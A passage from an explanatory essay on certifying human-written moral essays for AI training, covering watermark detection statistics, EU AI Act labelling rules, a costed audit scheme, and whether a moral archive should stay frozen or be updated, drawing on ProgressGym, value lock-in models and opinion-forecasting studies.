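When *h* is 0.4, watermarked text averages 0.6. Over 400 tokens, the standard deviation of a human text's average is 0.5/√400, or 0.025, so the watermarked text is four standard deviations above the human average. A human text would score that high about three times in 100,000. For a condolence note of 100 tokens, the gap is only two standard deviations, and about one human note in 44 would score that high. SynthID improves on this by running many rounds of the contest for each token. SynthID works poorly when the model has little choice of words, such as when quoting a psalm.

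Unlike hidden characters, this watermark survives copying by hand. Translating the text or having another model rewrite it can remove the mark, and people can run downloadable models that never add one. A missing watermark is therefore only weak evidence that a human wrote the text, though finding one is strong evidence of AI. Suppose AI wrote 24 percent of a batch of 1,000 essays, and 60 percent of those 240 carry a watermark that the collector can read. Removing the 144 watermarked essays leaves 856, of which AI wrote 96, or about 11 percent.

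### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer text-generating systems there to mark the output in a machine-readable form and to provide a way to detect the mark. This duty, in Article 50(2), took effect on August 2, 2026. An amendment that came into force just before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That deadline has passed, so the duty now applies to both old and new systems.

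The law covers less text than this suggests. In guidelines adopted in July, the European Commission (2026) excludes very short outputs, grammar corrections, minor polishing and translations, but includes summaries and rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. If the Polish carer in the earlier example had a chatbot translate her notes, the translation would not need a mark, but if the chatbot turned them into a structured essay, the essay probably would. Companies don't have to mark anything their systems generated before August 2, 2026, so the requirement doesn't apply to the previous four years of AI text.

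Constable and Hadley expected Microsoft, at least, to argue that plain text should be exempt. The guidelines define text as characters that people can read and interpret, and the list of excluded content has no general exception for plain text, though the guidelines require only what is technically feasible. In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that suggests how to comply. The law firm PLMJ lists signed and timestamped metadata and hard-to-remove watermarks among the code's methods. Until a common detection tool exists, a collector may have to check essays with several companies' tools.

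Under a separate duty in Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this to readers, unless a person has reviewed the substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Stanley Druckenmiller's op-ed would have needed no label in a European newspaper if an editor had checked its facts and argument. The rule does not cover private letters or fantasy novels. The maximum fine for breaking either duty is €15 million or, for companies, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

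Most of the moral writing a collector wants could therefore lack a visible label even if AI wrote it and everyone obeyed the law. The marks will help exclude some AI text, but they can't certify that the rest is human.

### A scheme for 1,000 moral essays

Suppose a university wants 1,000 essays of about 500 words on dilemmas the writers have faced. Every writer passes an identity check and signs the three-part declaration. Writers then choose how to show that the words are theirs: 200 write in a supervised room, 600 use an editor that logs keystrokes and revisions, and 200 write however they like and then discuss the essay with an interviewer for half an hour. The university screens every essay with the two detectors described earlier and timestamps the collection on the day it closes.

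The prices below are assumptions, except for the detectors' fees. Staff time is assumed to cost $40 an hour, and the price of the identity check uses the Guild's $10 fee as a guide.

| Layer | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | 1,000 at $10 | $10,000 |
| Handling declarations | 50 hours | $2,000 |
| Supervised writing | 20 sessions of 10 people, $200 each | $4,000 |
| Logging software and support | For 600 writers | $6,000 |
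| Interviews | 200 at half an hour each | $4,000 |
| Two AI detectors | All 1,000 essays | $600 |
| Timestamp and secure storage | One batch | $400 |
| Audit | 190 essays at one hour each | $7,600 |
| Planted fakes for the audit | 40 at $50 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | | **$36,600** |

That is about $37 an essay, before paying the writers. The timestamp is nearly free and the human checks cost the most, so a project with less money should cut the number of essays before it cuts the audit.

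The auditor draws 150 essays at random. For each one, the auditor recomputes the hash, confirms the identity check, and replays the log or reads the supervisor's notes. The auditor then calls the writer, changes a detail of the dilemma, and asks whether the verdict would change. People who thought the problem through can usually answer this, but so can people who adopted a chatbot's reasoning and understood it.

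If none of the 150 fails, the true rate of failures that the audit can detect is probably below 3/150, or 2 percent. To learn what the audit can detect, the university mixes in 40 fakes that have passed the earlier checks, without telling the auditor which they are. Half are AI essays that people typed out, and half are people's own prose built on a chatbot's argument. Suppose the auditor catches 18 of the 20 copied essays but only six of the 20 with borrowed ideas. Dividing the 2 percent limit by the share caught gives new upper limits of 0.02/0.9, or 2.2 percent, for copying and 0.02/0.3, or 6.7 percent, for borrowed ideas. These limits are uncertain because each share comes from only 20 fakes. If the auditor's real success rate with borrowed ideas were 12 percent, which these results don't rule out, the second limit would be about 17 percent.

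An accurate label for one of the logged essays might read: "A verified person submitted this essay, and it existed by March 14, 2027. The writer declared that no AI supplied its sentences or advised on the dilemma. The typing record is consistent with composing. A random audit of the collection found no false declarations, but it would miss many cases of borrowed ideas." The label should not call the essay "AI-free," and it should use "verified" only for the writer's identity. The audit supports a claim only about the collection as a whole. Because it would include only about 30 supervised essays, a clean result would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent.

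### Writers who cannot or will not accept monitoring

Tests based on typing logs are most likely to misclassify people whose typing is unusual. Condrey lists slow typists, people writing in a second language, children, the elderly, people with motor impairments, and blind writers who use screen readers. People who dictate leave no keystrokes to analyze. People who draft in a notebook and then type up the result look like copyists because they are copying their own text. Condrey cites a study of large writing assessments in which errors differed little between demographic groups, but the method itself was tested mostly on university-educated adults at desktop computers. If a strict timing test wrongly rejected 16.3 percent of the 600 logged writers, it would exclude about 98 honest people.

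Monitoring also collects more than the finished essay. A revision log keeps deleted sentences, so the university might hold "I was glad when he died" even though the essay says something gentler. Typing rhythm can also help identify a person. Condrey would round every interval down to a multiple of 5 milliseconds, which changes a one-second thinking pause by at most 0.5 percent but a 100-millisecond gap between keys by up to 5 percent. This blurs the personal rhythm more than the evidence of thinking, though the estimated privacy gain is a projection. A zero-knowledge proof could instead show that a log passed a test without revealing the log. This protects the deleted sentences, but the certificate is only as reliable as the test, and nobody can later run a better test on the original log.

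Some people have good reasons to refuse all of this. A woman who left a violent husband may not want her name in any database, and an undocumented farmworker may have no papers to show. A shelter or a church could vouch that each is a real person who has submitted only once, and keep their names to itself. But users would have to trust the shelter or church.

Leaving such people out can distort a collection more than a few undetected AI essays would. Suppose 65 percent of the 200 writers who refuse monitoring think a daughter may cut off her father, compared with 45 percent of the other 800. The figure for all 1,000 is 49 percent, so excluding the 200 moves the result by 4 points. If the university includes them and a tenth secretly take their verdict from a chatbot, that affects 20 essays, which can move the result by at most 2 points. These numbers are invented, and with enough cheating,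 including the 200 would distort the result more than excluding them. If the university records which route each writer took, researchers can decide whether to include the unmonitored essays.

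## Keeping the collection in step with changing circumstances

Certification lets a collector add new writing to an old collection while keeping the two distinct, but it doesn't settle whether to add any. By the end of 2032, an archive that closed in November 2022 will have been closed for ten years, and a model trained on it may be advising people whose laws, jobs and families have changed. If the collector keeps the archive open, the new writing will also reflect whatever influence chatbots have had on people's opinions.

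### Reasons to keep the archive closed

Later influence can't change a frozen archive. A collection that follows public opinion is exposed to the circular reasoning described earlier, in which a chatbot shifts people's judgments and its developer then treats them as support for the chatbot's values. An archive from 2022 preserves the earlier judgments, so researchers can measure how far opinion has moved and ask why. A closed archive is also hard to manipulate, because a lobby can't add letters to a file timestamped years ago. With an open collection, it could send in large numbers of letters or get its allies onto the committee that selects them.

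General principles also outlast the situations that produced them. Old rules against fraud, for example, still apply to cloned voices. James Madison defended old laws on related grounds in 1790. Thomas Jefferson had written to him that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should therefore expire after 19 years. Madison replied that the living owe something for the improvements the dead have left them, and that a government that people had to keep renewing would lose the respect that comes with age.

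### Reasons to open it

Jefferson's argument was about authority, so it applies even if the old rules are good. If a model advises care homes on when to override a resident's wishes, today's residents should have some say in the rules it follows, which an archive might not give them even if it contains exactly the right rule.

Nobody can ask the archive's writers new questions, either. Yakura and colleagues give this as a reason to build models of the past, since a model trained on pre-1930 text can generate answers to questions the writers never considered. But they warn that these answers don't establish what people in 1930 believed. The writers also can't hear the other side of a dispute, learn that they had a fact wrong, or take back what they wrote.

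An archive that is never updated keeps the errors of its time. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "value-lock" for the risk that a model trained on fixed text will keep reproducing older, less inclusive views after society's views have changed.

### What a 1958 archive would have missed

The American polling company Gallup has one of the longest records of a moral opinion changing. *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (Carroll, 2007) reports that in September 1958, 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people and 94 percent disapproved, and that approval was 20 percent in 1968 and 36 percent in 1978. By 2021 it had reached 94 percent, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021).

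A model that learned the majority view from a 1958 archive would have advised almost any interracial couple not to marry. In June 1958, Richard Loving, who was white, married Mildred Jeter, who was of Black and Native American descent, in Washington, D.C. A few weeks later, police arrested them at home in Virginia, where their marriage was a crime. The Supreme Court struck down such laws in 1967 in Loving v. Virginia.

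Could a collector have done better by projecting the trend? The straight line through the first two polls is

approval = 4 + 1.6 × (year − 1958).

A straight line through the 1958 and 1968 figures correctly predicts 36 percent approval for 1978, but it reaches 100 percent in 2018 and an impossible 105 percent in 2021. Forecasters usually avoid this by projecting the odds, meaning the share who approve divided by the share who don't. From 1958 to 1968 the odds rose sixfold, from 4/96 to 20/80. If they rise sixfold every decade, approval never reaches 100 percent, but the forecast for 1978 is 60 percent, which is much too high.

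The table compares these methods with two simpler ones: assuming that nothing changes after 1968, and using the most recent earlier poll. Figures are percentages.

| Year | Gallup's result | No change since 1968 | Straight line | Odds rising sixfold a decade | Most recent earlier poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 36 | 20 | 36 | 60 | 29 |
| 1991 | 48 | 20 | 57 | 94 | 43 |
| 2007 | 77 | 20 | 82 | 100 | 76 |
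| 2021 | 94 | 20 | 105 | 100 | 87 |
| Average error | | 44 | 6 | 25 | 5 |

The line does almost as well as regular polling without any new data, but this is partly luck. A collector who waited until 1978 and projected the odds from the previous decade would have predicted 95 percent for 2021, only one point too high, but 62 percent for 1991, 14 points too high. One accurate forecast is therefore poor evidence that a method works.

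The example also exaggerates how quickly archives go out of date, because Gallup describes this shift as one of the largest in its history. The polls are not perfectly comparable either, because the 1968 and 1978 questions were about marriage between "whites and non-whites," a broader category than the later wording.

The national figure obscures a large difference between Black and white respondents. In 1968, 56 percent of Black respondents approved, compared with 17 percent of white ones. Carroll notes that Gallup has no figures for Black respondents from 1958. A good archive from 1958 would have included Black newspapers and sermons, the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, on which the Supreme Court relied in 1967, and a 1948 decision in which California's highest court struck down that state's ban. The later majority's reasons were therefore already available, and a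 reader could have found them by weighing arguments rather than counting opinions, which would have given the wrong answer.

Many people also changed their minds. In 1991, 64 percent of adults under 30 and 56 percent of those aged 30 to 49 approved. Thirty years later nearly all of them were over 50, and 91 percent of Americans over 50 approved. An archive that closed in 1991 would show many living people holding an opinion they have since given up.

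### Predicting opinion and justifying it

Approval of interracial marriage first passed 50 percent between the polls of 1994 and 1997. If majority support made a moral view correct, the Lovings' marriage would have become acceptable only then, about two decades after Richard Loving died. Likewise, a collector with a perfect forecast in 1968 would have known that most Americans would still disapprove in 1978, but that would not have been a reason to disapprove.

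Trends can also lead to terrible practices. In 1907 Indiana passed a law for the compulsory sterilization of people it considered unfit, and by the late 1930s about 30 states had such laws. A collector who extrapolated from those decades would have predicted growing acceptance of compulsory sterilization.

The case for forecasting is stronger if people change their views because they hear good reasons. Pontus Strimling and colleagues propose this kind of explanation in their moral argument theory. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. If a view has more of the widely accepted arguments on its side, it gains liberal supporters faster than it loses them. Conservatives, who respond to both kinds of argument, then hear that view more often and gradually adopt it. Strimling, Eriksson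 and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, tested this on 33 issues with survey data from 94 societies. The balance of arguments predicted how opinion had changed, and the effect was stronger in societies that rely more on arguments about harm, fairness and liberty.

A forecast based on reasons at least lets a collector examine those reasons. But the theory explains which arguments spread, and an argument can spread because it appeals to more people without being better. Someone who thinks duties to parents matter for their own sake will not accept that they matter less because arguments from personal freedom spread easily. A forecast can suggest which views to reconsider, but the collector still has to assess the arguments for them.

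### ProgressGym and nine centuries of moral change

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the founding attempt to teach AI systems from the history of moral change in *ProgressGym*. They wanted to prevent AI from entrenching the moral blind spots of the present. They collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022 and tuned 18 language models to stand in for the people of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Each century has one model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The researchers used each model's answers to a 5,104-item questionnaire to score it on 19 dimensions, such as loyalty, fairness and willingness to deceive.

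An algorithm under test works through the centuries in order, training its own AI on each period model's moral preferences. There are three tasks:

- **Follow:** the AI should match the values of each century as it arrives.
- **Predict:** the AI should also resemble the centuries still to come.
- **Coevolve:** the period model also learns from the AI, and its values should still progress as they did in history.

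The simpler algorithms, which the team calls lifelong, retrain the AI on the current century's preferences. The extrapolative ones first project those preferences into the future. A preference for the first of two answers counts as +1, and a preference for the second counts as −1. If people preferred the second answer in one century and the first in the next, extending the trend in a straight line gives +3 for the century after that, so the algorithm trains the AI three times on the preference for the first answer.

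Projecting moral change along a curve can give strange results. Under the formula that Qiu and colleagues derive, a second-order projection from preferences of −1, +1 and +1 in three successive centuries predicts −5 two centuries later. If negative values mean approval of slavery, and people came to condemn it in the second century and still condemned it in the third, the formula would predict that their descendants would strongly approve of it.

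The table gives each type of algorithm's best score. The scores add up how closely the value profiles match.

| Task | Full score | Lifelong | Straight-line projection | Second-order projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.75 |
| Predict | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| Coevolve | 45 | 38.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |

An algorithm that makes no predictions scored best on the prediction task. Second-order projection narrowly won the coevolution task. Some combinations failed badly because repeated training destroyed the AI's ability to follow instructions. The team used only the smaller models and calls the results exploratory. The published comparison has no score for an AI that never updates, so it can't show how much any of these methods improves on a frozen archive.

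A bigger problem is that the period models also reflect modern writing. The team tuned all 18 from Meta's Llama 3, which had already been trained on an enormous amount of modern text. The thirteenth-century model's answer to a question about God and the king was that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king to be appointed by God, which sounds like a modern encyclopedia. The team also used another modern model, Mistral-7B, to clean the historical text and translate old English into modern English, so some of the words came from an AI. The period models gave similar answers on basic moral questions across all nine centuries. This may mean that basic morality is stable, as the team suggests, or only that the models were all built from Llama 3. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical values.

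The scoring also treats later values as better, because both the prediction and coevolution tasks reward resemblance to the values of later centuries, whatever those were. A century of growing cruelty would therefore count as progress, although the team describes the scoring as neutral about the direction of progress. The team also notes that projecting old trends can't supply a moral concept that nobody had yet thought of.

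### Two ways for values to get stuck

Tianyi Qiu, who led the ProgressGym project, later worked with a different team on the danger that it was meant to prevent. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, define lock-in as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade away. In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI learns from the people's beliefs and tells them its conclusion. They treat that as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence. If the AI gives the people's beliefs a weight of λ₁ and they give its conclusion a weight of λ₂, the group becomes certain of something false whenever

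(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The threshold for millions of users is less alarming than it looks, because people may give less weight to one member of a huge group. The model also assumes that people never talk to each other.

The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed a year of ChatGPT use by about 167,000 people and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. Variety declined over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward when new versions of the models arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. In a stricter analysis that followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed toward less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers aren't certain what caused the drops.

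A developer who trains only on a frozen archive breaks this loop by setting λ₁ to zero, so the AI can't feed people's opinions back to them. But the AI also can't learn anything people have discovered since the archive closed.

Three researchers at Google DeepMind examined the opposite danger, that an assistant may hold people to outdated values. In the model by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, circumstances change at speed *v*, and people adjust to them at rate *w*. An assistant pulls its user toward its picture of the user's values with strength α, and updates the picture at rate λ. In the long run, the distance between people's values and those that suit their circumstances is

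*v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*).

With the paper's default settings (α and λ at 0.1, *w* at 0.05), people's values lag 40 steps behind their circumstances, compared with 20 if they had no assistant. If the picture is frozen (λ = 0), the same equations imply that people's values move at one third of the speed of their circumstances (*w*/(α + *w*)), so the gap keeps growing. If institutions also follow public opinion, society slows down too, which the paper calls "double stagnation."

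These results depend on the strong assumption that some set of values is best for current conditions and that any distance from it is a loss. By that measure, people could count as worse off for being slow to follow a society that was becoming more cruel. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. Their simulations also involve no real people.

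Still, the two papers suggest that both extremes are risky, because learning quickly from people strengthens the loop in the first model and learning slowly increases the lag in the second. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) identifies a common intuition in research on change over time that AI should respond to gradual changes in norms instead of staying tied to one snapshot of preferences. But an AI can do that without its developers ever altering the snapshot if they keep newer evidence beside it.

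### Four designs for a collection

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive alone | Later influence can't alter it | It goes out of date | Baseline for measuring change |
| Archive plus extrapolation | Needs no new text | It extends old trends, good or bad, and can't foresee new concepts | Finding views that deserve another look |
| Archive plus small certified additions each year | Current testimony of known origin | Few people and few questions | Correcting the archive's judgments |
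| Continuous intake with screening | Large, varied and up to date | Borrowed ideas get through, and the collection may follow the models | General training text |

The third design is best for most moral questions, but only if the collector keeps the additions separate. Suppose an archive holds 100,000 judgments on interracial marriage from 1958, and the collector adds 1,000 new ones every year. If approval rises steadily from 4 to 36 percent by 1978, the average approval in the 20,000 additions is about 21 percent. Approval in the whole collection is then only about 7 percent, although the true figure is 36 percent. A model trained on the mixture would barely reflect the change. With dated layers, a user can look up what people thought in 1958 separately from what they think now.

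A collector making small additions also has to concentrate on a few questions. A thousand judgments on one dilemma give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but if the collector spreads them over 50 dilemmas, each gets 20 judgments and a margin of about 22 points. At the earlier estimate, a thousand essays a year would cost about $37,000 before the writers' fees, so the collector might follow five or ten important questions closely and check the rest every few years.

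Continuous intake may follow average opinion better than its critics expect. In the earlier example, screening left AI influence in about 13 percent of texts. Suppose those texts repeat the view of a model trained on the previous year's collection. If opinion moves by 1.6 points a year, the collection is only about a quarter of a point behind. A developer's bias causes a larger error. If tuning moves every new model 10 points toward one answer, the collection ends up about 1.5 points off. If half the texts repeat the model's view, the error grows to 10 points. These figures leave out people whom the model has sincerely persuaded, because no screening would remove what they write. As with model collapse, rare views could disappear while the average stays accurate.

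### Testing a design on later judgments

To compare these designs before choosing one, a collector can close the collection at an earlier year, use each design to predict what people would say later, and score the predictions against what people actually said.

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, ran a test of this kind on 63 moral opinions in the General Social Survey. They predicted the 2018 results as if the survey had ended in 2010, 2012, 2014 or 2016. One forecast assumed no change, another continued each opinion's past trend, and a third used the balance of arguments. To measure that balance, the researchers had people tick the arguments that they thought supported each side, then calculated how far the widely accepted ones favored one side. They used the trends across all 63 opinions to estimate how quickly an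 advantage of a given size moves opinion. The table shows the forecasts' typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

| Data end in | No change | Past trend | Balance of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 2012 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 2014 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 2016 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A frozen archive does much better here than in the marriage example. On a typical question, an eight-year-old answer was off by about 7 points, which would rarely turn a clear majority into a minority. Predictions based on arguments reduced the error by a third over eight years, but over two years they were no better than predictions based on the past trend. The test isn't perfectly strict, because the researchers surveyed people about the arguments after 2010. They assume that the balance of arguments stays stable over time, but Strimling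 and colleagues later acknowledged that nobody had tested this directly.

A collector of moral writing could close a trial collection at the end of 2010 and score how well it predicts judgments from 2011 to November 2022. Chatbots can't have shaped those later judgments, so any change in them came from people. For the third design, the collector would add a small sample of writing from each year and measure how much the error falls. The collector should choose the questions before looking at the later answers, and include some on which opinion stayed the same or reversed. Otherwise the test will favor extrapolation, as the marriage example does. The collector should also score different groups separately, since a prediction of 20 percent for 1968 would have been right for the country as a whole but badly wrong for Black Americans.

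If a model makes the predictions, its training data must not include anything from after 2010. Fine-tuning a current model on the old text, as in ProgressGym, would spoil the test because the model's original training data may already contain the answers.

Such a test measures only how well a design predicts opinion. To learn whether the archive already contained what was needed to correct it, the collector could take each question on which the majority reversed and search the older text for the new majority's main argument. If the argument is usually there, weighting the existing text better may help more than adding new text, but if it is usually missing, the collector needs to add text by new writers.

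### When to update and who decides

People give inconsistent answers even when their values haven't changed, so a collector shouldn't react to every difference. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases across several sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6 and 20 percent of the time, more often when the case involved difficult tradeoffs. Some people seemed to simplify their reasoning over time by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI should adapt to changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but that choices alone don't show which kind of change has occurred. A collector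 therefore needs people's reasons as well as their choices.

Random changes largely cancel out in a big sample. If the collector asks 1,000 people in each of two years and opinion is evenly divided, a difference of more than about 4.4 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. But a collector who follows 100 questions should expect about five to exceed that by chance, and should ask new participants any question that does before acting on the result.

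Any of these events would be a good reason to commission new testimony:

- A change in opinion passes the threshold twice, and people can explain what changed their minds.
- New evidence undermines a fact on which the old judgments relied, such as whether an animal feels pain.
- The people a rule affects object to it, however few they are.
- A gap audit finds a question that the archive doesn't answer.

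If the change appears mainly among heavy users of one chatbot, the collector should still record it but investigate before treating it as independent moral opinion.

Deciding what to collect should be separate from deciding which judgments a model acts on. Archivists can decide what to collect under published rules, provided they only add dated layers and never edit old ones. Which judgments a model acts on is a political and moral decision. Developers shouldn't make it alone, because they have an interest in the result and their own models may have caused people's judgments to change.

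A randomly chosen panel of citizens, which seems the obvious alternative, would have failed the Lovings. With 4 percent approval, a random panel of twelve would have had a 61 percent chance of including no one who approved of their marriage. The 94 percent who disapproved were living people too, but Jefferson's principle gave them authority only over their own marriages. A better panel would reserve seats for the people whom a rule affects most, hear the strongest arguments on both sides, and publish its reasons along with any dissent. Its decisions could also expire after a fixed period, perhaps much shorter than Jefferson's 19 years, so that a later panel would have to reconsider the question.
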